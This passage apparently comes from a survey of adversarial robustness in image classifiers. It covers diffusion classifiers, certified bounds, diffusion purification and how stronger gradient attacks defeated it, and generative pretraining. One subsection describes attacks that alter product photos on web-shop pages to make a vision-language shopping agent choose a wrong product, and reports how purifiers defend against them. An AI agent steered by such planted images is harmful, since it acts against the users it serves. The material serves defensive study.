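| Classifier | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
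|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| Adversarially trained for L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarially trained for L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |

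At a perturbation budget of 8/255, likelihood maximisation, which alters the input before classification, adds 40 points to the plain diffusion classifier's robust accuracy. With that step in place, replacing an ordinary classifier with a diffusion classifier adds only four points. The headline figure therefore comes mostly from altering the input. At the smaller L2 budget, the plain diffusion classifier does well by itself.

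RDC's lead of 4.8 points over adversarial training is also uncertain, because each figure comes from 512 images and has a margin of error of almost four points. The lead was larger on CIFAR-100 (53.12% compared with 42.67%), but that test used only 128 images. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the lead was less than two points, on 256 images.

The diffusion methods have their largest advantage in the last column. Adversarial training fails there because it prepared the networks for a different kind of change. But the plain diffusion classifier has exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack, so the attack apparently didn't fool it on any image. Either the classifier is extremely robust to small shifts or the attack didn't work. Raising the limit on the shifts until the attack had to succeed would have helped show which.

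RDC is also slow, taking 1.43 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. It reaches that speed only with a modified model that predicts the noise for all ten labels at once. With the original model, which handles one label at a time, RDC took 9.86 seconds and kept 80.07% accuracy at 8/255.

### How strong were the attacks?

Chen and colleagues checked for each of the usual causes of gradient masking. To test for randomness, they computed the classifier's gradient repeatedly and found that the results pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of about 0.98. Averaging the gradient over 5 or 10 runs did not help the attacker, although that test used only 64 images. They also tested for vanishing gradients and found that the classifier's gradients were similar in size to those of four adversarially trained networks.

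Likelihood maximisation is harder to check. It follows a gradient itself, so an exact attack needs second derivatives, and computing these through several steps takes a great deal of memory. The main evaluation therefore used BPDA, with the identity as the stand-in for this step. Chen and colleagues could afford exact gradients only for a version with a single step of likelihood maximisation:

| Steps of likelihood maximisation | Attack | Accuracy left |
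|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA | 69.92% |
| 1 | Exact gradients | 69.53% |
| 5 | BPDA | 75.67% |
| 5 | Likelihood-aware | 77.54% |

The close match in the first two rows is good evidence that BPDA works for one step. It is weaker evidence for five steps, because each step starts from the result of the last, so treating the whole chain as if it left the input unchanged is a cruder approximation. The four extra steps add 5.75 points, but no exact attack in these experiments has confirmed that gain. The best-tested version scores 69.53%, about the same as adversarial training.

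The likelihood-aware attack in the last row is a sensible idea. If an adversarial image already looks likely to the model, likelihood maximisation has little reason to move it. The attack therefore minimises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda\, L(x)$$

where y is the correct class and L(x) is the denoising error without a label. Chen and colleagues tried λ = 0, 1 and 10, and counted a success if any of the three worked. The attack left more accuracy than plain BPDA did. This may mean that likely-looking adversarial images are rare, but it could equally mean that the attack was poorly tuned. Another attempt copied the attack that Tramèr and colleagues used in 2020, which matches the class scores of a real photograph from another class. It left 90.04% accuracy, slightly above the 89.85% without any attack, so that attack evidently did nothing.

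The same team reduced the accuracy of the image-cleaning defence DiffPure much more, from a reported 71.29% to 44.53%, by using exact gradients, repeated runs and larger steps. They had no equally strong attack for five-step RDC.

Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that defences built on large diffusion models are difficult to evaluate fully under strong attacks. The *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) addresses the memory demands of full-gradient attacks. The natural next test would be a full-gradient attack on five-step RDC.

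### A proof that depends on the noise

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) saw that a stronger attack might still break diffusion classifiers. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, they therefore looked for a proof of robustness, which would hold however strong the attack was.

Their argument starts from a fact about noise. Take any function f of an image whose values lie between 0 and 1, and average it over noise of strength σ to get F(x) = E[f(x + σz)]. In any direction u of length 1, the slope of F is at most

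$$u^\top \nabla F(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top z)\,f(x+\sigma z)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,u^\top z)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

This limit depends only on the noise, so f itself can be as jagged as it likes. If the leading class has an average score of p_A and the runner-up p_B, an attacker has to move the image at least

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,(p_A - p_B)$$

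before the two can meet. This is a weaker form of the guarantee for randomized smoothing. It can never exceed about 1.25σ, whereas the form that Cohen and colleagues proved has no ceiling.

A diffusion classifier's error at one noise strength is an average of this kind, provided that the model's output stays between 0 and 1. The only complication is that the clean image is also the target, so moving the image moves the target too. With D pixel values and T noise strengths, the theorem is

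$$\big|p(y\mid x+\delta) - p(y\mid x)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t}\;\|\delta\|_2$$

The moving target contributes the term 2/√D, which is 0.04 for CIFAR-10, while smoothing contributes 0.80, so the two guarantees are nearly identical.

The certified distances are tiny. This formula can't give any image a certified L2 radius above 0.39, and with the classifier's normal weights the average radius is 0.0002. Changing a single pixel value by one level out of 255 already moves an image by 0.0039, so a radius of 0.0002 doesn't cover any change that an image file can store. The radius is so small because the formula divides by σ and the weights include low noise strengths. When Chen and colleagues gave no weight to noise strengths up to 0.5, the average radius rose to 0.156, which is equivalent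 to changing every pixel value by 0.7/255.

A certificate is only a lower bound on robustness, so the classifier with normal weights may well be more robust than the one with larger certificates. For the same reason, the theorem can't explain an accuracy of 36% or 76% at 8/255.

The theorem's guarantee comes from the added noise and the limit on the model's output. The proof makes no assumption about what the model learned, so a network with random weights would satisfy the same inequality. Training matters only because it gives one class a lead over the others, without which the certified radius is zero.

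### Classifying images that are already noisy

To get larger certificates, Chen and colleagues turned to the stronger guarantee. It requires a classifier that works on noisy copies of the image, so they derived a likelihood bound for an image that already contains noise of strength σ_τ. Their best version works like this:

1. Remove the noise once, without a label, to estimate the clean image.
2. Add more noise to the noisy copy, at many strengths above σ_τ.
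3. Remove the noise from each result again, this time with the label "cat", and measure how far it lies from the estimate in step 1.
4. Repeat step 3 for every label and choose the one with the smallest weighted total.

The classifier does this for 10,000 noisy copies of each image and takes a vote. The table shows the certified accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images at three L2 distances.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
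|---|---|---|---|
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| Same diffusion model removes the noise, ordinary network classifies | 76.6% | 59.8% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% |

These results are well above the 51% that the five-network ensemble CEAR certified at a distance of 0.5. However, the largest distance reported is 1.0, where certified accuracy is 38.2%, and covering the usual budget would require a distance of 1.74.

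The computation takes about a billion runs of the network for each CIFAR-10 image. The classifier can reduce this by using the same noisy copies for every label, so that differences in the noise no longer obscure differences between the labels, and by dropping unlikely classes early. Even so, certifying one 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet image took about 28 hours on one graphics card. Chen and colleagues describe the benefits as primarily theoretical.

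### The objective or the averaging?

Unlike an ordinary network, the plain diffusion classifier is trained to model images and averages its answer over many noisy copies of the input. The results on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 0.5 help separate the effects of these two differences. HybViT, the second classifier in the table, is one network trained both to model and to classify images, but it uses only the ordinary classification output to make predictions.

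| Classifier | Trained to | Averages over noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | model images | no | 0% |
| HybViT | model images and classify | no | 0% |
| Smoothed ordinary network | classify noisy images | yes | at least 43% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | model images | yes | at least 70.7% |

Noise averaging looks like the main source of robustness. The two classifiers that don't average have no robustness, although both learned to model images. Both classifiers that average are provably robust on many images, including one that learned only to classify. Modelling images seems to help classifiers that average, but not at every distance. At a distance of 1.0, an earlier method of training ordinary classifiers on noisy images certified 38.0%, almost the same as the noised diffusion classifier's 38.2%, though it used ten times as many noisy copies, which makes larger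 certificates easier to obtain.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of likelihood maximisation, which moves an image to raise its likelihood before an ordinary classifier labels it. One version averaged the denoising error over all noise strengths before each move, so it altered the image in nearly the same way on every run. The other picked one noise strength at random for each move, so the alterations differed between runs. Both versions follow the same gradient on average, but under the BPDA attack, accuracy was 2.34% with the first and 71.68% with the second. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the random version smoothing the classifier's output. Randomness also makes an attack harder to carry out, which could account for part of the gap, although they say they allowed for this by averaging gradients over 100 runs.

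The less random step did much better when placed before a diffusion classifier, with an accuracy of 73.24%. This fits the same explanation, since a diffusion classifier does its own averaging. It also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the step is designed to reduce denoising errors and a diffusion classifier uses those errors to choose a label.

Another result casts doubt on whether these classifiers work by estimating likelihood. They apply Bayes' rule using a bound on log p(x|y), which holds only with the weights from its derivation. Developers usually train diffusion models with other weights, which produce better pictures. In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, a diffusion classifier classified 94.92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly with the training weights, but only 44.53% with the weights from the derivation. The derived weights put most of the emphasis on very weak noise,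 where the results for different labels hardly differ and the model may have had little training. The score-based classifier shows that likelihood can classify photographs accurately when calculated another way.

Averaging errors over noise strengths isn't enough to make a classifier robust either. When Chen and colleagues built the faster model that predicts the noise for all labels at once, they first trained it with the usual classification loss. It still scored images by averaging these errors, and it classified 82.48% of clean test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%. They hypothesize that a model has to learn robust features to remove noise, and that the classification loss doesn't require this. The model could no longer remove noise, and its errors had grown to around 10, far outside the range the theorem assumes, so its scores could change much faster than the theorem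 allows. Training the fast model to copy the original model's noise predictions restored the robustness.

Chen and colleagues also found that using fewer noise strengths hardly affected clean accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy. They attribute this to the score tracking the likelihood less closely. Less averaging would have the same effect, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

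A later variant by Mei and colleagues uses a small diffusion network to turn an image into a picture standing for its label, instead of modelling photographs. They report better robustness than earlier diffusion defences with less computation. If this robustness holds against stronger attacks, a full model of the data is unnecessary for it. A 2025 method trains an ordinary classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), this method relies heavily on randomness at prediction time, and its robust accuracy drops substantially when the attacker averages over that randomness. The same paper notes that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, all rely on adversarial training.

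A third variant adds a form of adversarial training to a diffusion classifier. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) trains the image generator Stable Diffusion to remove noise from attacked images under their correct labels. It reports 82.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and 86.05% with an L2 budget of 0.05. The attack is probably too weak, because the first budget lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image about 55 times as far as the second, yet accuracy is only about three points lower.

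### Evidence from sketches, snow and cartoons

Researchers have also compared generative classifiers on natural changes to images. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built a classifier from an autoregressive model, which turns an image into a sequence of discrete codes and predicts them from coarse to fine. The model computes the likelihood directly, without adding noise. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the classifier was almost as accurate as a diffusion classifier (89.3% compared with 90.3%). On sketches of the same classes, it scored 34.0%, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and between 44% and 55% for ordinary networks.

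Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that the diffusion classifier's strength on sketches probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective. The comparison supports this only loosely, because the two models also differ in design and in how they represent images. A third classifier, built on a model closely related to diffusion models that also learns to turn noise into images, scored only 3.9% on the sketches, but it was also poor on photographs, at 50.3%.

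Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for other changes in *CNS-Bench*. They generated pictures with gradually more snow or an increasingly cartoon-like style, and measured how much accuracy each classifier lost. A diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for one that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The gap widened as the changes became stronger. So even on natural changes, the diffusion classifier's advantage depends on the type of change, and none of these tests involved an attacker.

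### One model with two ways of reading it

The autoregressive study does contain one useful comparison that the attack studies lack, because it tested the same model with and without noise averaging. The model's codes are very sensitive. Adding noise too faint to see changed 69% of them, and the likelihood changed as well. Chen, Inouye and Gao therefore added up the likelihood over several noisy versions of the image's internal features f:

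$$\tilde p(x\mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{S} p\big(Q(f + z_i)\mid y\big)$$

where Q converts the features into codes and each z_i is a fresh sample of noise. With ten samples, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 88.3% on ordinary photographs and from 36.0% to 40.4% on sketches. The gains were about the same size, so averaging made the classifier better in general without making it especially robust to sketches.

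The same experiment, with attacks in place of sketches, could show how much of a diffusion classifier's robustness comes from averaging. Researchers would classify the same images with one diffusion model, using both its exact likelihood, as Zimmermann and colleagues calculated it, and its average denoising error. They would also train a network with the same architecture to classify noisy images directly, and average its answers over the same number of noisy copies. They would attack each classifier at several budgets, using exact gradients averaged over the noise. If only the exact-likelihood classifier failed, the averaging would be responsible. If the directly trained network also failed, as the one with the classification loss did, learning to model images would matter as well.

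## Can a generative model clean an attacked input?

A diffusion classifier has to score every label. Purification uses the diffusion model only to clean the image and leaves the labelling to an ordinary network, so a defender can add it to an existing classifier without retraining anything. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure:

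1. Mix the image with random noise up to a moderate level, exactly as in the diffusion model's training.
2. Run the diffusion model from that level back to zero, removing a little noise at each step and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

Likelihood maximisation keeps the cleaned image within a small distance of the input, but DiffPure sets no such limit.

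### How much noise to add

The noise is supposed to drown the attack. Write p_t for the distribution of clean images after noising to level t, and q_t for that of attacked images. Nie and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

where D_KL measures how different the two distributions are. With enough noise, the denoiser receives nearly the same input whether or not anyone attacked the image, and it should return a natural picture of the right class.

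Too much noise also hides the object, and the denoiser may replace it with a different one. In their tests, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. For CIFAR-10, they added noise only up to a tenth of the way through the noise schedule. At that level, the noise changes a typical pixel value by about 43 levels out of 255, while the attacker can change it by at most 8.

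That comparison makes the noise look more effective than it is. The attacker's small changes can add up to an L2 distance of 1.74 in one chosen direction. Noise spreads over all 3,072 directions and typically moves the image only about 0.17 along the attacker's. A network that is sensitive to that direction could still detect the attack easily. The theorem proves that noise brings the two distributions closer, but not that they are close at the noise level DiffPure uses.

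In the first tests, on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with one classifier and 71.29% with a larger one, about five points more than the best adversarially trained networks that used no extra data. It also held up better against attacks not used in adversarial training. Against an attack that slightly shifts pixels, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a network adversarially trained for L∞ changes kept 4.8%.

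When the researchers removed the noise deterministically, without adding fresh noise, accuracy under attack dropped to 39.86%. They took this as a sign that randomness protects the classifier, but it could also mean that randomness had weakened the attack.

### Better gradients

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the whole chain of denoising steps, but storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation along the chain. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

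*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) attacked a shorter chain instead, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so the ordinary gradient fits in memory. With the smaller classifier, PGD combined with EOT left 74.38% accuracy using the adjoint method and 46.84% using the shorter chain. With the larger classifier, the shorter chain left 51.13%. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD even with gradients from the shorter chain, leaving 63.60% accuracy with the smaller classifier.

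Later tests agree closely. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 noise samples per step, and measured DiffPure's accuracy at 45.83%, compared with 44.53% under Chen and colleagues' attack. An adversarially trained network of the smaller design kept 63.38% under AutoAttack, so DiffPure, which had been ahead, was now more than 15 points behind.

Lee and Kim also tested a purifier called GDMP, which steers the denoising so that the output stays similar to the input. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under their attack. Without the steering, its accuracy under their attack was 38.44%, presumably because staying close to an attacked input preserves some of the attack.

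Purification didn't help adversarially trained classifiers either. Under attack, one such network was 69.03% accurate without a purifier and 58.24% accurate with one. Nie and colleagues, using the adjoint method, had reported a gain from this combination.

### Steering the denoiser

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, dispute the idea that purification returns images to natural data. That argument treats the denoiser as a fixed filter. But the denoiser is a neural network whose input depends on the attacked image, and it has weaknesses of its own. Write x_T for the noisy image and x_0 for the purified one. The attacker's gradient is then

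$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial x_{T-1}}{\partial x_T}\right)^{\!\top} \cdots \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} L$$

Every factor after the first describes how one denoising step responds to a small change in its input. An attacker who follows this gradient therefore changes the denoiser's output at each step, and can steer it towards an image the classifier gets wrong.

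They describe this loosely in their theorem as optimising the denoiser's parameters, but the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The theorem also doesn't establish how often the attack succeeds within a given budget, so the case against DiffPure still depends on experiments.

Those experiments needed correct gradients. Several earlier attacks had used checkpointing, which stores the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else when needed. Kassis and colleagues found five faults in how earlier attacks computed or averaged their gradients:

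- Attacks averaged over too few noise samples, because the code purified the copies one at a time.
- A rounding difference meant that the denoiser could run at slightly different noise levels on the forward and backward passes.
- The backward pass did not always reuse the noise from the forward pass. This matters little for DiffPure but can distort gradients for steered purifiers.
- For steered purifiers, the code ignored the influence of the original image on the steering.
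- One attack tool had implemented Lee and Kim's shorter chain incorrectly.

The fourth fault hid almost all the weakness of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide generation. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. With the gradient restored, accuracy was 25.78% when the label was chosen by a vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure.

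### One failure or a majority?

The two MimicDiffusion figures differ so much because a random purifier can lead to a different answer each time. Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier on 15% of its purified copies. A tester who purifies it once gets a correct answer 85% of the time. If any failure among ten copies counts as a successful attack, the defence succeeds only 20% of the time. A majority vote over the ten copies is correct 99.9% of the time.

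The right rule depends on the application. Someone trying to get past a spam filter can resubmit the same image until it gets through, so a single failure of the filter is enough. Adversarially trained networks are normally deterministic, so they have the same robust accuracy under every rule.

The table shows Kassis and colleagues' results, each on 256 images. The CIFAR-10 results use a budget of 8/255 and ten purified copies, and the ImageNet results use a budget of 4/255 and eight copies.

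| Purifier | Images | Any failure counts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure, convolutional classifier | ImageNet | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, transformer classifier | ImageNet | 21.09% | 32.81% |

DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore at most 17.19% if any failure counts. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because the earlier tests purified the final image only once. Under that older rule, accuracy was 48.05% with the repaired code and a short, ten-step attack, about the same as before. Much of the difference comes from the stricter rule. That rule is also stricter than "one failure in ten" suggests, because the test checked a set of copies after each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first failure.

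Better gradients also made a difference. An earlier full-gradient attack had left accuracy at 36.91% when any failure counted, though some of the difference may be because the earlier test used PGD and the new one used AutoAttack.

### What voting over copies can and can't do

A majority vote over purified copies is a self-ensemble, and for DiffPure it recovers about 22 of the points lost under the strict rule. But the resulting 39.45% is no better than the results for a single purification. Lee and Kim had found the same with up to 40 purified copies. At a higher noise level, combining the copies raised clean accuracy by about eight points, but accuracy under attack stayed about the same.

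As with the earlier network that combined 50 noisy runs, voting removes luck from each prediction, but an attacker who fools most of the copies still succeeds.

Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack for this situation. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, often in the opposite direction to its neighbours. The new low-frequency attack passes the changes through adjustable smoothing filters, so neighbouring pixels shift together. With 128 copies voting, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73% and 3.13% for the two classifiers. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0% for all three classifiers tested. The attack limits changes using a measure of visual similarity rather than a maximum of 8/255 per pixel value, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 45% and 39%.

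Smooth changes survive purification because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Noise of 43 levels hides a change of 8 levels in one pixel, but averaged over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels it amounts to only about 5 levels, so a shift of 8 across the whole patch still shows. A fine pattern of the same strength would in principle be just as detectable, but natural photographs contain many smooth variations and little pixel-by-pixel speckle, so the denoiser tends to remove the speckle and keep the smooth change. Because this happens in nearly every noised copy, a vote across the copies can't correct any resulting error.

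Switching between different purifiers may not help either. Wang and colleagues computed attacks through one diffusion purifier and tested them on other purifiers, including simple filters and image compression. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with perturbations of at most 4/255. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which makes transfer easier, but this can't fully explain the result because attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers.

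### Compression and randomness

DiffPure still keeps some accuracy under norm-limited attacks. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, investigated why and found that purification moves attacked images further from their originals, contrary to the obvious explanation that it moves them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the original was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it.

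Most of that movement comes from the purifier's own noise. When Liu and Wei purified one clean image repeatedly with fresh noise, the results spread out to a radius of 3.28. When they fixed the noise and varied the input instead, the radius of a group of nearby images shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. So each draw of the noise determines a new point, usually some distance from the original, and the purifier moves all the nearby images towards it.

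They measure this compression as

$$\text{compression rate} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x+\eta) - f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

where f_ξ is the purifier with its noise fixed at ξ and η is a small random change to the image. A rate of 0.23 means that less than a quarter of the change reaches the classifier. If adversarial changes shrank as much as random ones, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 would have only about 1.8/255 left.

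To separate compression from randomness, Liu and Wei let the attacker know the noise in advance. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.9% under plain PGD to 23.7%. The table shows how the result depends on the number of noise steps, out of a possible 1,000.

| Noise steps | Compression rate | Accuracy when the attacker knows the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
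| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

The same relationship held for other ways of removing the noise. Deterministic denoising compressed less (0.281 at 100 steps) and kept only 10.9%. Newer purifiers such as *NADD* (2026) amplify the noise. This should compress the image more if this account is right, but it also lowers clean accuracy.

Liu and Wei call the remaining 48 points gradient masking due to randomness. About half of that comes from using a weak attack, since stronger attacks that don't know the noise had already reached 45%. The other 20 points or so are harder to classify, because having to choose a change before the purifier draws its noise is a real obstacle for an attacker in practice. Liu and Wei compare EOT to a transfer attack because it optimizes a change against an average over many draws, and that change is then tested on a single new one. The change had a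 cosine similarity of only about 0.17 with the best change for that draw. But the protection is weak when an attacker can keep trying until a favourable draw comes up.

Their analysis also suggests why smooth attacks work so well. Diffusion models compress changes that lead away from natural images and mostly preserve those that lead to other natural images. Smooth changes probably resemble natural variation more than speckle does.

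### Realistic compression

Other purifiers use no randomness. Lossy image compression discards fine detail, which may remove the attack. Some learned compressors then reconstruct the image as accurately as they can, which often makes it look blurred, while others invent plausible new detail, such as the texture of leaves, to make it look realistic. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on ImageNet and found the realistic ones harder to attack. With CRDR, a compressor whose realism can be adjusted, a classifier kept 21.18% accuracy at high realism and 8.60% at low realism under the strongest of several attacks with a budget of 8/255.

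Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself protects the classifier, and that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. Their main tests used only ten PGD steps, however. On 5,000 images, they also ran longer attacks at the same budget:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Realism slows the attacker, and some advantage remains after 400 steps. Part of that advantage comes from better accuracy on clean images (62.02% compared with 46.14%). At 4/255 the advantage is larger, with accuracy of 19.22% compared with 7.68% after 400 steps. These results are still far below those of adversarial training, and putting the realistic compressor in front of eleven already robust classifiers lowered the accuracy of all of them.

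Another compressor in the same study is a good example of masking. A classifier run on its output kept 78.72% accuracy under direct PGD at 8/255, almost its clean accuracy. When the attackers took gradients from a separate network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

### Purifiers for AI agents

Purification could help protect AI agents that read web pages, because anyone who supplies a picture for a page can use it to attack the agent. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The agent had to choose a requested product from five on a web-shop page, and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent pick it. The attack budget was 64/255, so the changes were visible but the product was still recognisable.

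The attacker in the main test knew the agent's model but not the defence, and designed the changes to survive the resizing and compression that websites apply. On 60 attacked pages, a fast four-step diffusion purifier kept accuracy at 85.0%. It lowered accuracy on clean pages by three points. JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and added noise, set to lower clean accuracy by no more than the purifier did, kept at most 40.0% accuracy on the attacked pages. On 273 further pages, with a wider set of attacks, accuracy was 83.2% with the purifier and at most 44.0% with the other defences.

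When the attacker also knew the defence, accuracy on the 60 pages fell to 57.5% with the purifier and 8.3% with JPEG compression. A version of the purifier with stronger noise kept 80.8% but lost 5.3 points of clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues treat these accuracies as upper bounds. The attack ran for 60 steps with only two noise samples per step, compared with 20 against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, so a better attack may well lower them.

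Small text is a separate problem because many purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels, the input size of their diffusion model. On 250 questions about text in photographs, this lowered accuracy by 35.7 points even without an attack. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles reduced the loss to 10.8 points when the agent averaged its scores over four purified copies, and to 4.0 points when it took a vote over twenty.

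## Does generative pretraining make the models built on it robust?

A diffusion classifier runs its generative model for every prediction, whereas generative pretraining uses the generative task only at the start. A network first learns to produce or reconstruct data, usually without labels, and developers then build an ordinary classifier or an assistant on top of it. Language models, the largest example, learn to predict text before developers train them to follow instructions. The finished model doesn't compare how likely an input is under each class, so pretraining can make it robust only by giving it internal features that are hard for an attacker to change.

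### Filling in hidden parts of images

The masked autoencoder (MAE) divides an image into patches, hides most of them, and learns to fill in the hidden ones. If M is the set of hidden patches, the loss is the average squared difference between each patch x_i and the network's reconstruction of it:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \|\hat x_i - x_i\|_2^2$$

Developers then discard the part of the network that reconstructs the hidden patches, add a classification layer, and fine-tune the model on labelled images. BEiT and PeCo work similarly, but for each hidden patch they predict a code from a fixed list instead of pixel values.

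For *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023), Huang, Dong and colleagues pretrained the same vision transformer in five ways, fine-tuned each version on ImageNet without attacks, and ran white-box attacks on it. One of the five methods, MoCo v3, trains the model to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph. It is the only one that uses neither labels nor reconstruction.

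| Pretraining | No attack | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

AutoAttack reduced every version's accuracy to less than half a percent at a budget of 1/255, a quarter of what researchers normally allow on ImageNet. At 0.5/255, all three generative methods did worse under AutoAttack than ordinary training with labels. PeCo did better than label training under PGD, but PGD is a weaker attack.

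Huang and colleagues attribute MAE's extra weakness to its training target, raw pixels. To match them, a network has to reproduce fine texture as well as shapes, and ordinary attacks consist largely of fine patterns. When they filtered the fine detail out of clean images, MAE lost more accuracy than the other methods, as this explanation predicts. But the explanation accounts for differences among models that all fail at a very small attack budget, so a better reconstruction target would probably not have made any of them robust.

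Masked pretraining can leave a classifier easier to attack, but it can also improve accuracy on difficult images that are not adversarial. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports 68.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong, compared with 33.1% for a network of the same size trained only with labels. In Dünkel and colleagues' experiments with generated snow and cartoon styles, pretraining without labels also gave more robustness than pretraining with labels on a larger dataset.

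### What the loss measures

The training objectives explain why these two results can both be true. Write ℓ(x) for a network's error on an image x. Masked pretraining, denoising and adversarial training then minimise, in that order,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(x+\sigma z)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta)\Big]$$

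The generative pretraining loss is an average over natural images, so it doesn't depend on what the network does at the unnatural points around them. Even an average over those points would barely change because of a rare weakness. Suppose the error is 0.1 almost everywhere near a photograph and 10 at one point in a million. The weakness raises the average by only about 0.00001, but an attacker who follows the gradient needs only one such point. Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't fix this, because the classification loss is also an average over natural images.

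Denoising comes closer than MAE to training for robustness, since the network sees many noisy copies of each image. But as in purification, random noise moves an image only slightly in the direction an attacker would choose. Features learned by denoising are therefore probably more stable than MAE's, but they probably won't survive an attack at the usual perturbation budget.

### Classifiers on frozen diffusion features

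Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tested such features directly. They took diffusion models that had trained without labels and froze their weights. To classify an image, their method works like this:

1. Add noise to the image at one chosen level.
2. Run the diffusion network once and read off the activations of one inner block.
3. Average the activations over the image, and pass the result to a small classifier with a single linear layer or a single attention layer.

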